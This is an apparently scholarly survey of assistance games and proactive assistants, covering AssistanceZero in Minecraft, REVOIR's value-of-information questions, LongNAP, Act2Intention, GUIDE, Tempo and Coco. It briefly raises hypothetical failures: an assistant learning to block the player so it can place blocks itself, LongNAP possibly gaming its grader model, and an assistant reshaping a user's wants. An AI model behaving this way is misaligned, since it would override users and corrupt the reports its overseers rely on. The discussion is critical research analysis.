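Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the video game *Minecraft* with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player sees a blueprint of a house, and an assistant that can't see the blueprint tries to help build the house. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each empty or filled with one of nine kinds of block. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each wrong one. The test houses did not appear in training.

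The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used method that adjusts a policy directly according to the rewards it earns. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it might then learn to keep the player from building so it could place the blocks itself. The best PPO assistant built 7.2 percent of the house.

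Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the house from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go. A neural network takes in the history of the session and produces four outputs:

- the probability of choosing each assistant action
- an estimate of the total future reward
- the probability of each kind of block at every position in the finished house
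- the probability of each action the player might take next

A search then uses these outputs to simulate possible futures. It picks a promising assistant action, draws a likely player action, works out the resulting situation and estimates the reward from the predicted house. If a position has an 80 percent chance of being stone, placing stone there earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. At 40 percent, the same move loses 0.2 points on average, so waiting is better. When the search reaches a future it hasn't examined before, it uses the network's estimate of future reward and passes the result back to the earlier steps. After many repetitions, it favors the action it has tried most often.

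Training repeats this process over many simulated games. The first output learns to match the search's choices, and the second learns to match the rewards that followed. The third learns from the true blueprint, and the fourth from the simulated player's actions.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the result with two assistants trained by copying. The first, which worked like autocomplete, learned to predict a player's next action from 10,000 simulated sessions with the blueprint removed, and acted only when it was confident. The second started from the same network and then learned to imitate recordings of an experienced human helper. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings for it. The table shows average results with a simulated player.

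| Assistant | House completed | Player's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | n/a |
| Autocomplete-style predictor | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitator of a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three helpers, in varying orders and without being told which helper they had. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert who couldn't see the blueprint either. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

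Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one example, the assistant built the walls too high. The player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the others. In training, the network had learned how simulated players' actions related to the finished houses, so one removal could change its prediction for a whole row of blocks without a programmed rule. The network needs memory to use such evidence, and a version without memory contributed nothing to the house.

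Help that saves a player more actions may not always be better. In *What Can I Do for You* (2026), a study of AI companions in virtual reality games, fully automated help reduced players' engagement, and most participants preferred companions that talked with them or let them stay in control. The companions differed in several ways, so the study doesn't show how much help is too much. Still, a reward function that counts only correct blocks would leave out the player's enjoyment of placing them.

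### What the comparison isolates

AssistanceZero's advantage is large, but it doesn't come from goal inference alone. Its house predictor is a network trained by supervised learning, with the true blueprints as labels. The imitator learned to help from nine sessions with a human helper, while AssistanceZero practiced in a simulator that scored every block against the true blueprint, so it also learned from situations its own mistakes had created. AssistanceZero had also trained with the same simulated player used in the simulated test, an advantage it didn't have in the study with real people.

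Access to the true houses during training was not enough either. When the researchers trained PPO assistants to predict the house as well as help build it, none built more than 2.8 percent of it. The separate search seems to have been essential for learning to use the predictions.

Yet in a test with another simulated player, the finished assistant did about as well without the search, building 27.3 percent of the house with it off and 27.0 percent with it on. Without the search, the assistant is a policy trained to imitate the search. Imitation can thus produce a good assistant if there is a good helper to imitate and enough practice in the situations that the imitator's own actions lead to. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test an imitator trained on a comparable amount of human help.

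The method also needs goals that a computer can store and score. A dataset of houses provides them, but nobody has a similar dataset for most of what people want at home or at work. Patel and Chernova raised this labeling problem about household assistants.

### Cloned players make better training partners

The simulated player matters because the assistant learns to respond to that player's behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them with a human helper, and then compared several ways of modeling the builders.

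Two models learned from reward alone, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO model included some randomness, which made it approximately noisily rational. Other models used behavioral cloning. A final group used piKL, which searches for rewarding actions but starts from the cloned policy's probabilities, so it favors actions that people tend to take.

The researchers scored each model by cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action a person took. Lower scores are better. The table shows the scores for people building alone and how much of the house each model finished on its own.

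| Model of the player | Cross-entropy | Finished after 10 minutes | Finished after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reward only (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Cloned | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Cloned, with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | n/a | 80% | 95% |

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a score of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of 15 percent for the right action, and 6.85 to about 0.1 percent. The models trained only on reward had exact information about what the player wanted to build, but people don't build houses in the most efficient order.

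The cloned player predicted single actions best but built too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated. Adding the player's previous action to its input improved its predictions considerably but didn't make it build faster. De Haan and colleagues saw a similar mismatch between prediction and performance in driving and Atari games.

Adding planning to the cloned player made it slightly less accurate and brought its speed close to that of real people. Changing how strongly piKL favors human habits adjusts this balance. When it favored them less, it finished 82 percent of the house in 10 minutes with a cross-entropy of 2.28, compared with 65 percent and 1.91 when it favored them more.

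The team trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others. Assistants trained with the piKL players performed best, and those trained with the reward-only players performed worst. The best assistant in the study therefore used habit prediction to model the person and goal inference to choose how to help.

### Choosing questions by their value

The Minecraft assistant can't talk, but *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the assistance game to conversations, where users often make ambiguous requests. Its program, REVOIR, makes the same kind of calculation as the robot with the kettle.

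A language model first proposes several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. For each candidate question, REVOIR simulates the answers a user might give, revises the weights and estimates how good its response would then be. It asks the best question if

E[value of acting after the answer] − cost of the question and answer > value of acting now.

An assistant deciding whether to act now can take into account the chance that the user will correct a mistake. This differs from the approach of the cooking assistant BALI, which asks whenever it is uncertain. A robot that can't tell whether a man wants tea or wants to go to the garden doesn't need to ask before clearing the shoes from the hall, because that helps either way.

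In simulated cooking tasks, users had hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 percent of new users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 49.5 percent, about the same as a system that always asked, but REVOIR asked one-eleventh as many questions.

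On ambiguous factual questions, a version that tried to minimize its uncertainty gave answers that were almost as good but asked more questions. The researchers then let simulated users correct wrong answers. In a test with a small language model, REVOIR asked fewer questions than the other methods and also needed fewer questions and corrections combined. This agrees with Liang and colleagues' finding that corrections can provide much of the information that questions would.

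When GPT-5.4-mini spent longer on general-purpose reasoning before replying, it asked very few questions and its answers did not consistently improve.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only when combined with a second. In the cooking tasks, it also had to ask all its questions before starting work. Language models simulated all the users. In 72 of 89 cases, human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer, but real users may ignore questions or answer carelessly.

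### How hard the game is to solve

Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best assistant is PSPACE-complete, even when actions have predictable effects, so computer scientists believe no efficient program can solve the problem in general. But the proof relies on unusual cases in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

The outlook is much better if the person is competent alone, always accepts useful help and loses nothing when help is useless. Fern and colleagues showed that an assistant can then offer whatever help is most likely to be useful at each step. It misses more chances to help than an assistant that knows the goal, but on average the difference is at most the entropy of the goals, a measure of how uncertain the goal is at the start. For 1,000 equally likely goals, that limit is about 10. In many real tasks, however, useless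 help leaves the person worse off, as the unwanted kettle does.

A person and an assistant may also have to learn from scratch how to work together. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a game with many rounds. In each round, the person sees what she currently wants and acts, and the assistant responds to her action. With ten possible wants and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, possible pairs of policies.

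The researchers give efficient learning algorithms that earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would earn, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible over many rounds. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. This limit is for the worst case, so a particular assistant may do far better.

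The guarantee holds only if the person follows a prescribed learning algorithm and the assistant observes the reward after each round, and few real assistants could count on either. It allows the person's wants to change from round to round, but not in response to earlier rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that learning has fundamental limits when wants do respond to earlier rounds. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an assistant that changes what its user wants, such as one that gets her used to tea.

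### Whether people have a utility function

All these games represent what a person wants as a single reward function, which economists would call a utility function. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) objects that people may not have one. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality often cannot be measured on a common scale.

Suppose the man with the walking frame cares about both his independence and his safety. Fetching his tea for him would make him safer but less independent. A reward function has to include a figure for how much risk of a fall an unaided trip is worth. If Berlin is right, there may be no correct figure. An assistant in the game can be unsure what the figure is, but Spizzirri argues that it can't represent the possibility that none exists.

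One reply is that the game needs much less than a person's whole system of values. Laidlaw and colleagues note that θ can be any information that defines the task, such as a set of tests that a computer program should pass. This is a good answer for building a house from a blueprint, and Spizzirri himself accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for limited tools that people monitor. It doesn't help with the tea example, where the conflict between values is part of the task.

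A second reply is to keep several scores and rank two options only when one is at least as good as the other on every score. Clearing the shoes from the hall makes the man safer and no less independent, so the assistant can do it without comparing the two values. Spizzirri responds that in many other choices, each option is better on one score. The assistant must then apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask the person. Spizzirri thinks that asking about every decision is impractical.

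For a household assistant, the last option seems less of a problem than he suggests. The assistant has to ask only about real conflicts, and one answer about tea might serve for months. But the designer still has to decide that the man's answer should settle the matter, even if he gives it when he feels unusually steady. Observation can't justify that decision, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed for inferring wants from behavior in general.

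A designer might use a utility function to predict a person or to choose the assistant's actions, and the objection also applies only to the first use. An assistant can predict a person without assuming that he maximizes anything, as the cloned *Minecraft* players show, but it needs a score, or at least a partial ranking, to decide which of its own actions would help him.

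## Assistants that learn from computer use

A phone or laptop can record far more of what its owner does than a household robot can observe. Several companies and research groups are building assistants that learn from these records, or from conversations, and offer help before the user asks.

### What companies say their agents know

OpenAI released always-on agents called Dots in September 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reported that they run on the GPT-6 Astra model, that each has its own cloud computer, and that they compete with Meta's agent, Muse.

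OpenAI describes dots in terms of goals. Its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) says they "learn what matters to you" and find ways to help before the user asks. The launch announcement, *Introducing dots*, calls them "an extension of you". According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users give their dots goals, define what the agents may do alone and can add custom rules, and a separate check takes place before a dot acts.

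These statements are compatible with either way of modeling a user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot detects an unexpected increase in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. It can do this without a model of the particular user, since almost everyone wants to pay less. In another, a dot watches for apartments within the user's budget, which the user can state.

OpenAI has said more about ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT once relied on saved notes, which tended to become outdated. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced dreaming, a method that curates memories in the background from the user's chat history. The Decoder reported that, with a newer version, the score for taking personal preferences into account rose from 31.4 to 71.3 percent. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT plans a trip around a user's liking for wildlife photography and quiet restaurants. A system could produce the same plan whether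 it stored that liking as a habit or as a goal. These accounts concern ChatGPT's memory, so they don't establish how Dots model their users.

### Predicting the next eight actions

*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) presents LongNAP, a program that predicts what someone will do next on a device. The researchers trained and tested it on 1.9 million screenshots from 20 people's phones, covering about 1,800 hours of use over four weeks in 2021.

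The paper illustrates the method with a researcher who has just received reviews of a paper. It works in five steps:

1. **Labeling.** A vision-language model turns the screenshots into short descriptions of actions. Each covers about 15 seconds on average, which gave about 360,000 actions in all.
2. **First reasoning.** LongNAP takes the latest 16 actions and writes a brief note about what may come next, such as a revision of the paper.
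3. **Retrieval.** A keyword search uses that note to find relevant notes from earlier predictions. These might record that the researcher puts off writing, prefers the messaging app Slack and delegates work to coauthors.
4. **Prediction.** LongNAP writes a revised note and predicts the next eight actions, such as checking a dashboard of experiments, opening Slack and messaging the coauthors.
5. **Reward.** Another model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compares the prediction with what the researcher did next and scores the resemblance from 0 to 1. Training makes high-scoring reasoning and predictions more likely, and the best note goes into memory for later use.

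Shaikh and colleagues compared LongNAP with behavioral cloning, using the same seven-billion-parameter model for both. They trained a separate version for each person on the first two weeks of data and tested it on the fourth week.

| Method | Average resemblance to real actions |
|---|---|
| Same model, untrained | 0.18 |
| Same model, cloned from recorded actions | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash with retrieved examples | 0.27 |
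| LongNAP | 0.38 |

The researchers count a prediction as well aligned if it scores at least 0.5, which usually means that the main actions match but some details or their order may differ. LongNAP's predictions were well aligned 17.1 percent of the time, rising to 25.9 percent for its highest-confidence predictions. When it made 20 attempts, at least one was well aligned in 36.3 percent of cases. These rates are low for an assistant that acts on its own, though high for a task with so many possible answers.

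Cloning did much better for people with repetitive habits. For one participant, who used the phone almost exclusively for online surveys, the cloned model scored 0.40, compared with 0.46 for LongNAP.

Gemini supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so LongNAP may have learned to produce outputs that Gemini in particular scores highly. To check, two of the researchers compared outputs themselves, and they chose LongNAP's in 79 percent of the comparisons that included it.

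LongNAP's notes often describe the user's habits and preferences, and they improve its forecasts. In a test on five users, removing the written reasoning lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.30. But the reward depends only on the predicted actions, so a note that gives the wrong reason for the right action still earns the full reward. Shaikh and colleagues do not establish whether the notes are accurate.

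### The snoozed alarm

Shaikh and colleagues introduce the prediction task with the example of someone who snoozes an alarm at 7:00, 7:01 and 7:02. A plausible forecast is that the user will snooze it again, then dismiss it and open the phone. They also released SleepWalk, a simple assistant that passes LongNAP's predictions to a program that can operate a computer. If such an assistant controlled the phone, it could carry out the forecast by silencing the alarm.

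Even a very accurate forecast would be a poor reason to snooze the user's alarm automatically. A correct snooze saves a couple of seconds, but snoozing on a morning when the user would have got up could make them late.

Even perfectly accurate predictions of a user's actions would not reveal the user's goal, because the same three snoozes fit several goals. A user who is struggling to get up on time might want a louder alarm. Someone who set the alarm early to doze would want the assistant to leave it alone, and someone who is ill might want it off for the day. If the user never chooses a louder alarm, nothing would lead LongNAP to predict one, and an assistant that executes LongNAP's predictions would never try it.

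The forecast is still useful if the assistant has another source of information about the goal. If the user usually gets up at 7:20 and the calendar shows a train at 7:30, the assistant can warn the user the night before that getting up at the usual time will leave too little time to catch it.

Shaikh and colleagues note that habitual procrastinators may not want a program that helps them procrastinate, and suggest borrowing methods for asking social media users about their values. The LongNAP experiments measured only prediction.

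### Benchmarks that name intentions

Other researchers have systems identify what the user is trying to do. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of phone use with 72,511 intentions, such as ordering a latte without ice through a particular app. Its three tasks are dividing a stream of actions into segments and naming the intention behind each, predicting the next intention, and carrying it out.

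The researchers score a named intention by comparing it with a reference sentence. A program converts both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how closely the lists match, with 1 as a perfect match. A small model trained on the benchmark divided the actions correctly every time but scored only 0.49 for naming the intentions. Most of the low scores came from answers that were too general or left out details. The perfect result for dividing the actions is probably less impressive than it looks, because participants described their intentions when they switched apps, and an app switch is easy to detect.

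The best trained model scored 0.42 at predicting the next intention. Yan and colleagues also tested the whole process, from observed actions to a completed task, and the best combination succeeded 22.7 percent of the time. Success rose to 47.6 percent when they supplied the correct intention. Wrong guesses therefore caused many of the failures, but carrying out the task was also difficult.

The prediction task is habit prediction with larger units, because the system forecasts the user's next intention from a list of past intentions, a user profile and the time. If someone orders a latte every morning, the system can predict the order without knowing whether the person wants caffeine or a break from work.

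However, the larger units seem to help. A model that predicted the next intention from raw actions scored 0.17, compared with 0.40 for one that used a list of intentions. Yan and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the length of the raw records, so some of the benefit may come from a good summary.

In *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied people who were still working out what they wanted. They recorded 67.5 hours of video of 54 novices using programs such as Photoshop and Excel. Participants worked on open-ended tasks and said aloud what they were thinking. In the benchmark, a model gets a short stretch of video without the narration and must identify the user's state (one of nine, such as exploring or frustrated), what the user is trying to do, and what kind of help, if any, the user needs.

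The best model picked the right intention from four choices 71.4 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 65.4 percent under a stricter rule that required it to choose the right answer over each wrong one separately. The best result for identifying the user's state was 44.6 percent. Models often misclassified frustration as purposeful work, an understandable error because repeated use of the undo button can mean either confusion or careful refinement.

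Most models were also poor at noticing when someone needed help. Users needed it in 66 percent of the cases, so a program that always answered yes would have been right that often. Only one of the eight models was more accurate, at 69.8 percent. All eight date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better.

The best model chose help much more accurately when it was given the user's intention. It picked the right kind of help from four options 55.0 percent of the time from the video alone, 62.2 percent when also given the user's state, and 82.8 percent when given the intention as well. This supports inferring goals before helping, but it may overstate the benefit, because the descriptions of intentions and of suitable help came largely from the same narration, so the intention may have revealed part of the answer.

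### From screen activity to life goals

We can learn little about what a person wants in the long run from their intention to order coffee or align two shapes. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) presents Tempo, a system that tries to infer people's long-term aims and lets them correct its inferences.

Tempo describes a person's computer use at four levels. It turns screenshots into operations, such as reading a web page, then groups operations with a common purpose into actions. It combines actions into recurring activities, and finally proposes "strivings", which are pursuits that outlast any one project. If someone updates a budget spreadsheet, looks up schools and texts a partner about them, Tempo could group these as planning a move and then propose that the person wants to live somewhere more affordable.

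If the real aim is a stable home for a growing family, the user can rewrite the striving to reflect that. Users can also merge or remove entries and move an activity to a different striving. Tempo keeps these edits and treats them as constraints on later inferences. Before it starts observing, it asks twelve questions about things a screen may not show, such as the person's roles, recent changes and sources of stress.

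Fourteen people used Tempo on their laptops for a week, then rated the results on a scale from −3 to 3. The strivings averaged 1.25 for accuracy, and 80 percent of them scored at least 1, compared with 79 percent for each of two simpler versions. One of these versions lacked the twelve answers, and the other lacked both those answers and the levels between screenshots and strivings.

The versions differed more when participants judged whether the strivings reflected their priorities and not just their activities. The full system averaged 1.46 for individual strivings, compared with 1.16 without the answers. When participants judged whether each set as a whole reflected what mattered to them, the simplest version scored 0.07, while the two with intermediate levels scored 0.57 and 0.79. For a student developing a game, the simplest version proposed that he was refining its feel through play-testing,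 while the full version proposed that he was establishing a professional identity outside his course.

A statement can therefore accurately describe what someone is doing without explaining why. But more ambitious statements can be worded confidently and still be wrong. One participant pointed out, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer". Others found that Tempo had inferred too much from their initial answers or had combined unrelated activities because they happened at about the same time.

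Sapkota and colleagues also describe how an assistant could use the strivings. Late one night, the first author was looking at a service for monitoring relatives' health and safety. An assistant without access to the strivings suggested comparing products. An assistant with access to them connected the search to his wish to stay close to his family abroad and identified a conflict with a university deadline. It suggested setting aside 30 minutes to finish the comparison and then sending his parents an update. This is one example from the system's designer, and the study did not measure whether such suggestions helped participants.

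### Learning when help is welcome

A proactive assistant can guess a user's goal correctly and still interrupt at a bad time. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) presents Coco, a desktop assistant that focuses on this problem. One part of Coco watches the screen and, every few seconds, writes down what has changed, what the user probably wants to do, and whether an offer of help would be worth the interruption.

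Coco's memory links these individual observations to general statements about the user. When it forms a new statement, it searches for similar ones and either revises them or adds the new one. It uses the most recent observations and most relevant general statements to interpret what happens next. The model's instructions for this step are not to treat what is on the screen as proof of a lasting preference.

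Coco also learns from how its suggestions turn out, and rewrites its earlier judgment when the user rejects one. It searches the record for missed opportunities too, such as a task the user repeated many times or eventually gave to another AI tool. Without this search, Coco could avoid rejection by never making suggestions.

Ten people used Coco for a week. Shao and colleagues counted a thumbs-up as a success, a thumbs-down or dismissal as a false alarm, and a request made while Coco was silent as a miss. They combined these counts into an F1 score, which Patel and Chernova also used for household robots. The score rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week. On the first day, six of the ten people received no suggestion they found helpful, but all six later did.

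The record from one researcher's own week shows how Coco learned when to offer help. By the second day, it had learned that a visible "TODO" often meant an opportunity to help. By the fifth, it offered help when the researcher was filling in a TODO but not when they were only scrolling past. By the seventh, it distinguished writing new material, where the researcher welcomed help, from adding checked content, which they preferred to do alone.

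All ten participants used the version that learned, so some of the improvement may have come from people learning how to use Coco. The F1 score measures whether they welcomed a suggestion, not whether Coco had correctly identified what they wanted. In a separate test with simulated users, writing down the observation and the probable intention improved the decision to help in five of six comparisons, but the test didn't separate their effects.

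Related systems use memory to decide whether an old intention still matters. *ProMemAgent* (2026) instructs its model to speak only when an earlier moment shows that something needs doing and the user now has a chance to do it. Its tests check whether the assistant keeps pursuing an intention the user has already resolved. *MemoProAgent* (2026) adds a filter that drops accurate memories that aren't worth interrupting the user for.

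Learned habits can also help a system work out what someone needs. In *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) point out that the same behavior can imply different needs in different people. Their desk robot divides a person's routine into phases and learns what help to give in each. In a five-day test, versions without this memory were cautious and missed many chances to help. When the person's routine changed, the robot recovered after one update.

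### What counts as the right answer

Researchers can check a forecast of the next action by waiting to see what happens, though in practice they rely on a model to describe what happened. LongNAP's labels are machine-written descriptions of screenshots. In a test on desktop recordings, a similar labeling method without access to clicks or keystrokes scored only 0.60 for its match with human descriptions. People could in principle settle most disagreements about what the user did by watching the recording, but they could not settle disagreements about the user's reasons that way.

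Each system in the table gets its right answers from a different source, and each source leaves something open.

| System | Source of the right answer | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| LongNAP | A model's description of the user's next actions | Whether the user wanted help with them |
| Act2Intention | A sentence the user wrote when switching apps | Why the user wanted to do that task |
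| GUIDE | A model's reading of the user's narration, after review by the researchers | Aims the user didn't mention |
| Tempo | The user's ratings after a week | Whether the user would agree later |
| Coco | The user's reaction to a suggestion | Whether Coco understood the reason for it |

Only 13,149 of the intentions in the Act2Intention test data came from real users, and language models generated the other 82 percent. For the generated ones, a model wrote the intention first and an AI agent then acted on it, so the correct intention is certain. But the actions show how an AI agent pursues a goal rather than how a person does. Yan and colleagues also discarded attempts that failed or left out important steps. That makes sense for teaching a system to complete tasks, but it removes the failed plans that a system would need to recognize in real users.

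In *Anticipate and Learn*, Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used simulated conversations to test an assistant that prepares between conversations for future requests. It reduced the number of turns users needed by 14.8 percent, but the test's designers had written the users' needs in advance and marked which ones an assistant could predict from earlier ones.

Researchers have a reason to favor predicting actions, because actions are easier to collect than intentions. The phone records used for LongNAP supplied about 18,000 labeled actions per person in four weeks, without any effort from the users. Act2Intention collected an average of 146 stated intentions per person in two months, even though participants had agreed to provide them. LongNAP's training also needs a score for every attempt, and the user's next actions provide one automatically. A method that depended on intentions would need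 someone to state them or a model to guess them.

Scoring forecasts against past behavior can also penalize a helpful system. If an assistant proposes a louder alarm but the user snoozed again in the recorded data, the proposal counts as an error, even if the user would have welcomed it. The researchers don't necessarily consider prediction sufficient. Shaikh worked on both LongNAP and Tempo, and the paper on Tempo argues that better models and more data can't always determine why someone did something.

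### Whether users can supply the missing answer

Asking users to confirm an inferred goal gives researchers evidence that a recording lacks, but users can misjudge whether the inference is right. Sapkota and colleagues found that several participants accepted strivings without checking the evidence because the strivings felt validating. A related tendency is the Barnum effect, in which people see vague personality descriptions as uniquely true of themselves. The researchers therefore describe strivings as interpretations that can help people understand themselves, not as objective records of their goals.

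Rejecting a goal is easier than replacing it. One participant said, "I don't really know what the goal is myself", and wanted Tempo to offer alternatives. Seeing how Tempo had reached its conclusions helped people find errors. When they could follow the chain from actions to activities to strivings, 93 percent said they had enough information about Tempo's reasoning, compared with 43 percent when they saw only screenshots. The strivings also differed between the two displays, so the display may not explain the whole difference.

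Being observed also changed how some participants behaved. One worked harder than usual during the study, and another blocked WhatsApp. The recorded behavior and the confirmed goals may therefore describe who participants hoped to be. Once a user edits a goal, Tempo never changes it without permission, so an overly hopeful correction would continue to constrain its inferences. The study included only one editing session and did not test whether corrections improved later inferences.

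Users can correct only what a system shows them. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT has a page where people can view and change a summary of its memories, but according to the headline of Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, OpenAI admits users can't see all of it. Some of Coco's participants also wanted to see more of what it had learned.

Confirmation is more dependable as a check on a single action. Act2Intention is designed to show the user a proposed task and carry it out only if the user accepts, so a wrong guess about coffee doesn't have to lead to an unwanted order. Yan and colleagues haven't yet tested whether real users find the suggestions useful or well timed.

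A user's answer can also depend on when the assistant asks. If it asks at 7:02 whether to snooze the alarm, a sleepy user may well say yes. If it had asked the night before what to do after the third snooze, the same user might have chosen a louder alarm. Both answers are sincere, but an assistant that records only the first will conclude that the snoozing it predicted is also what the user wanted.
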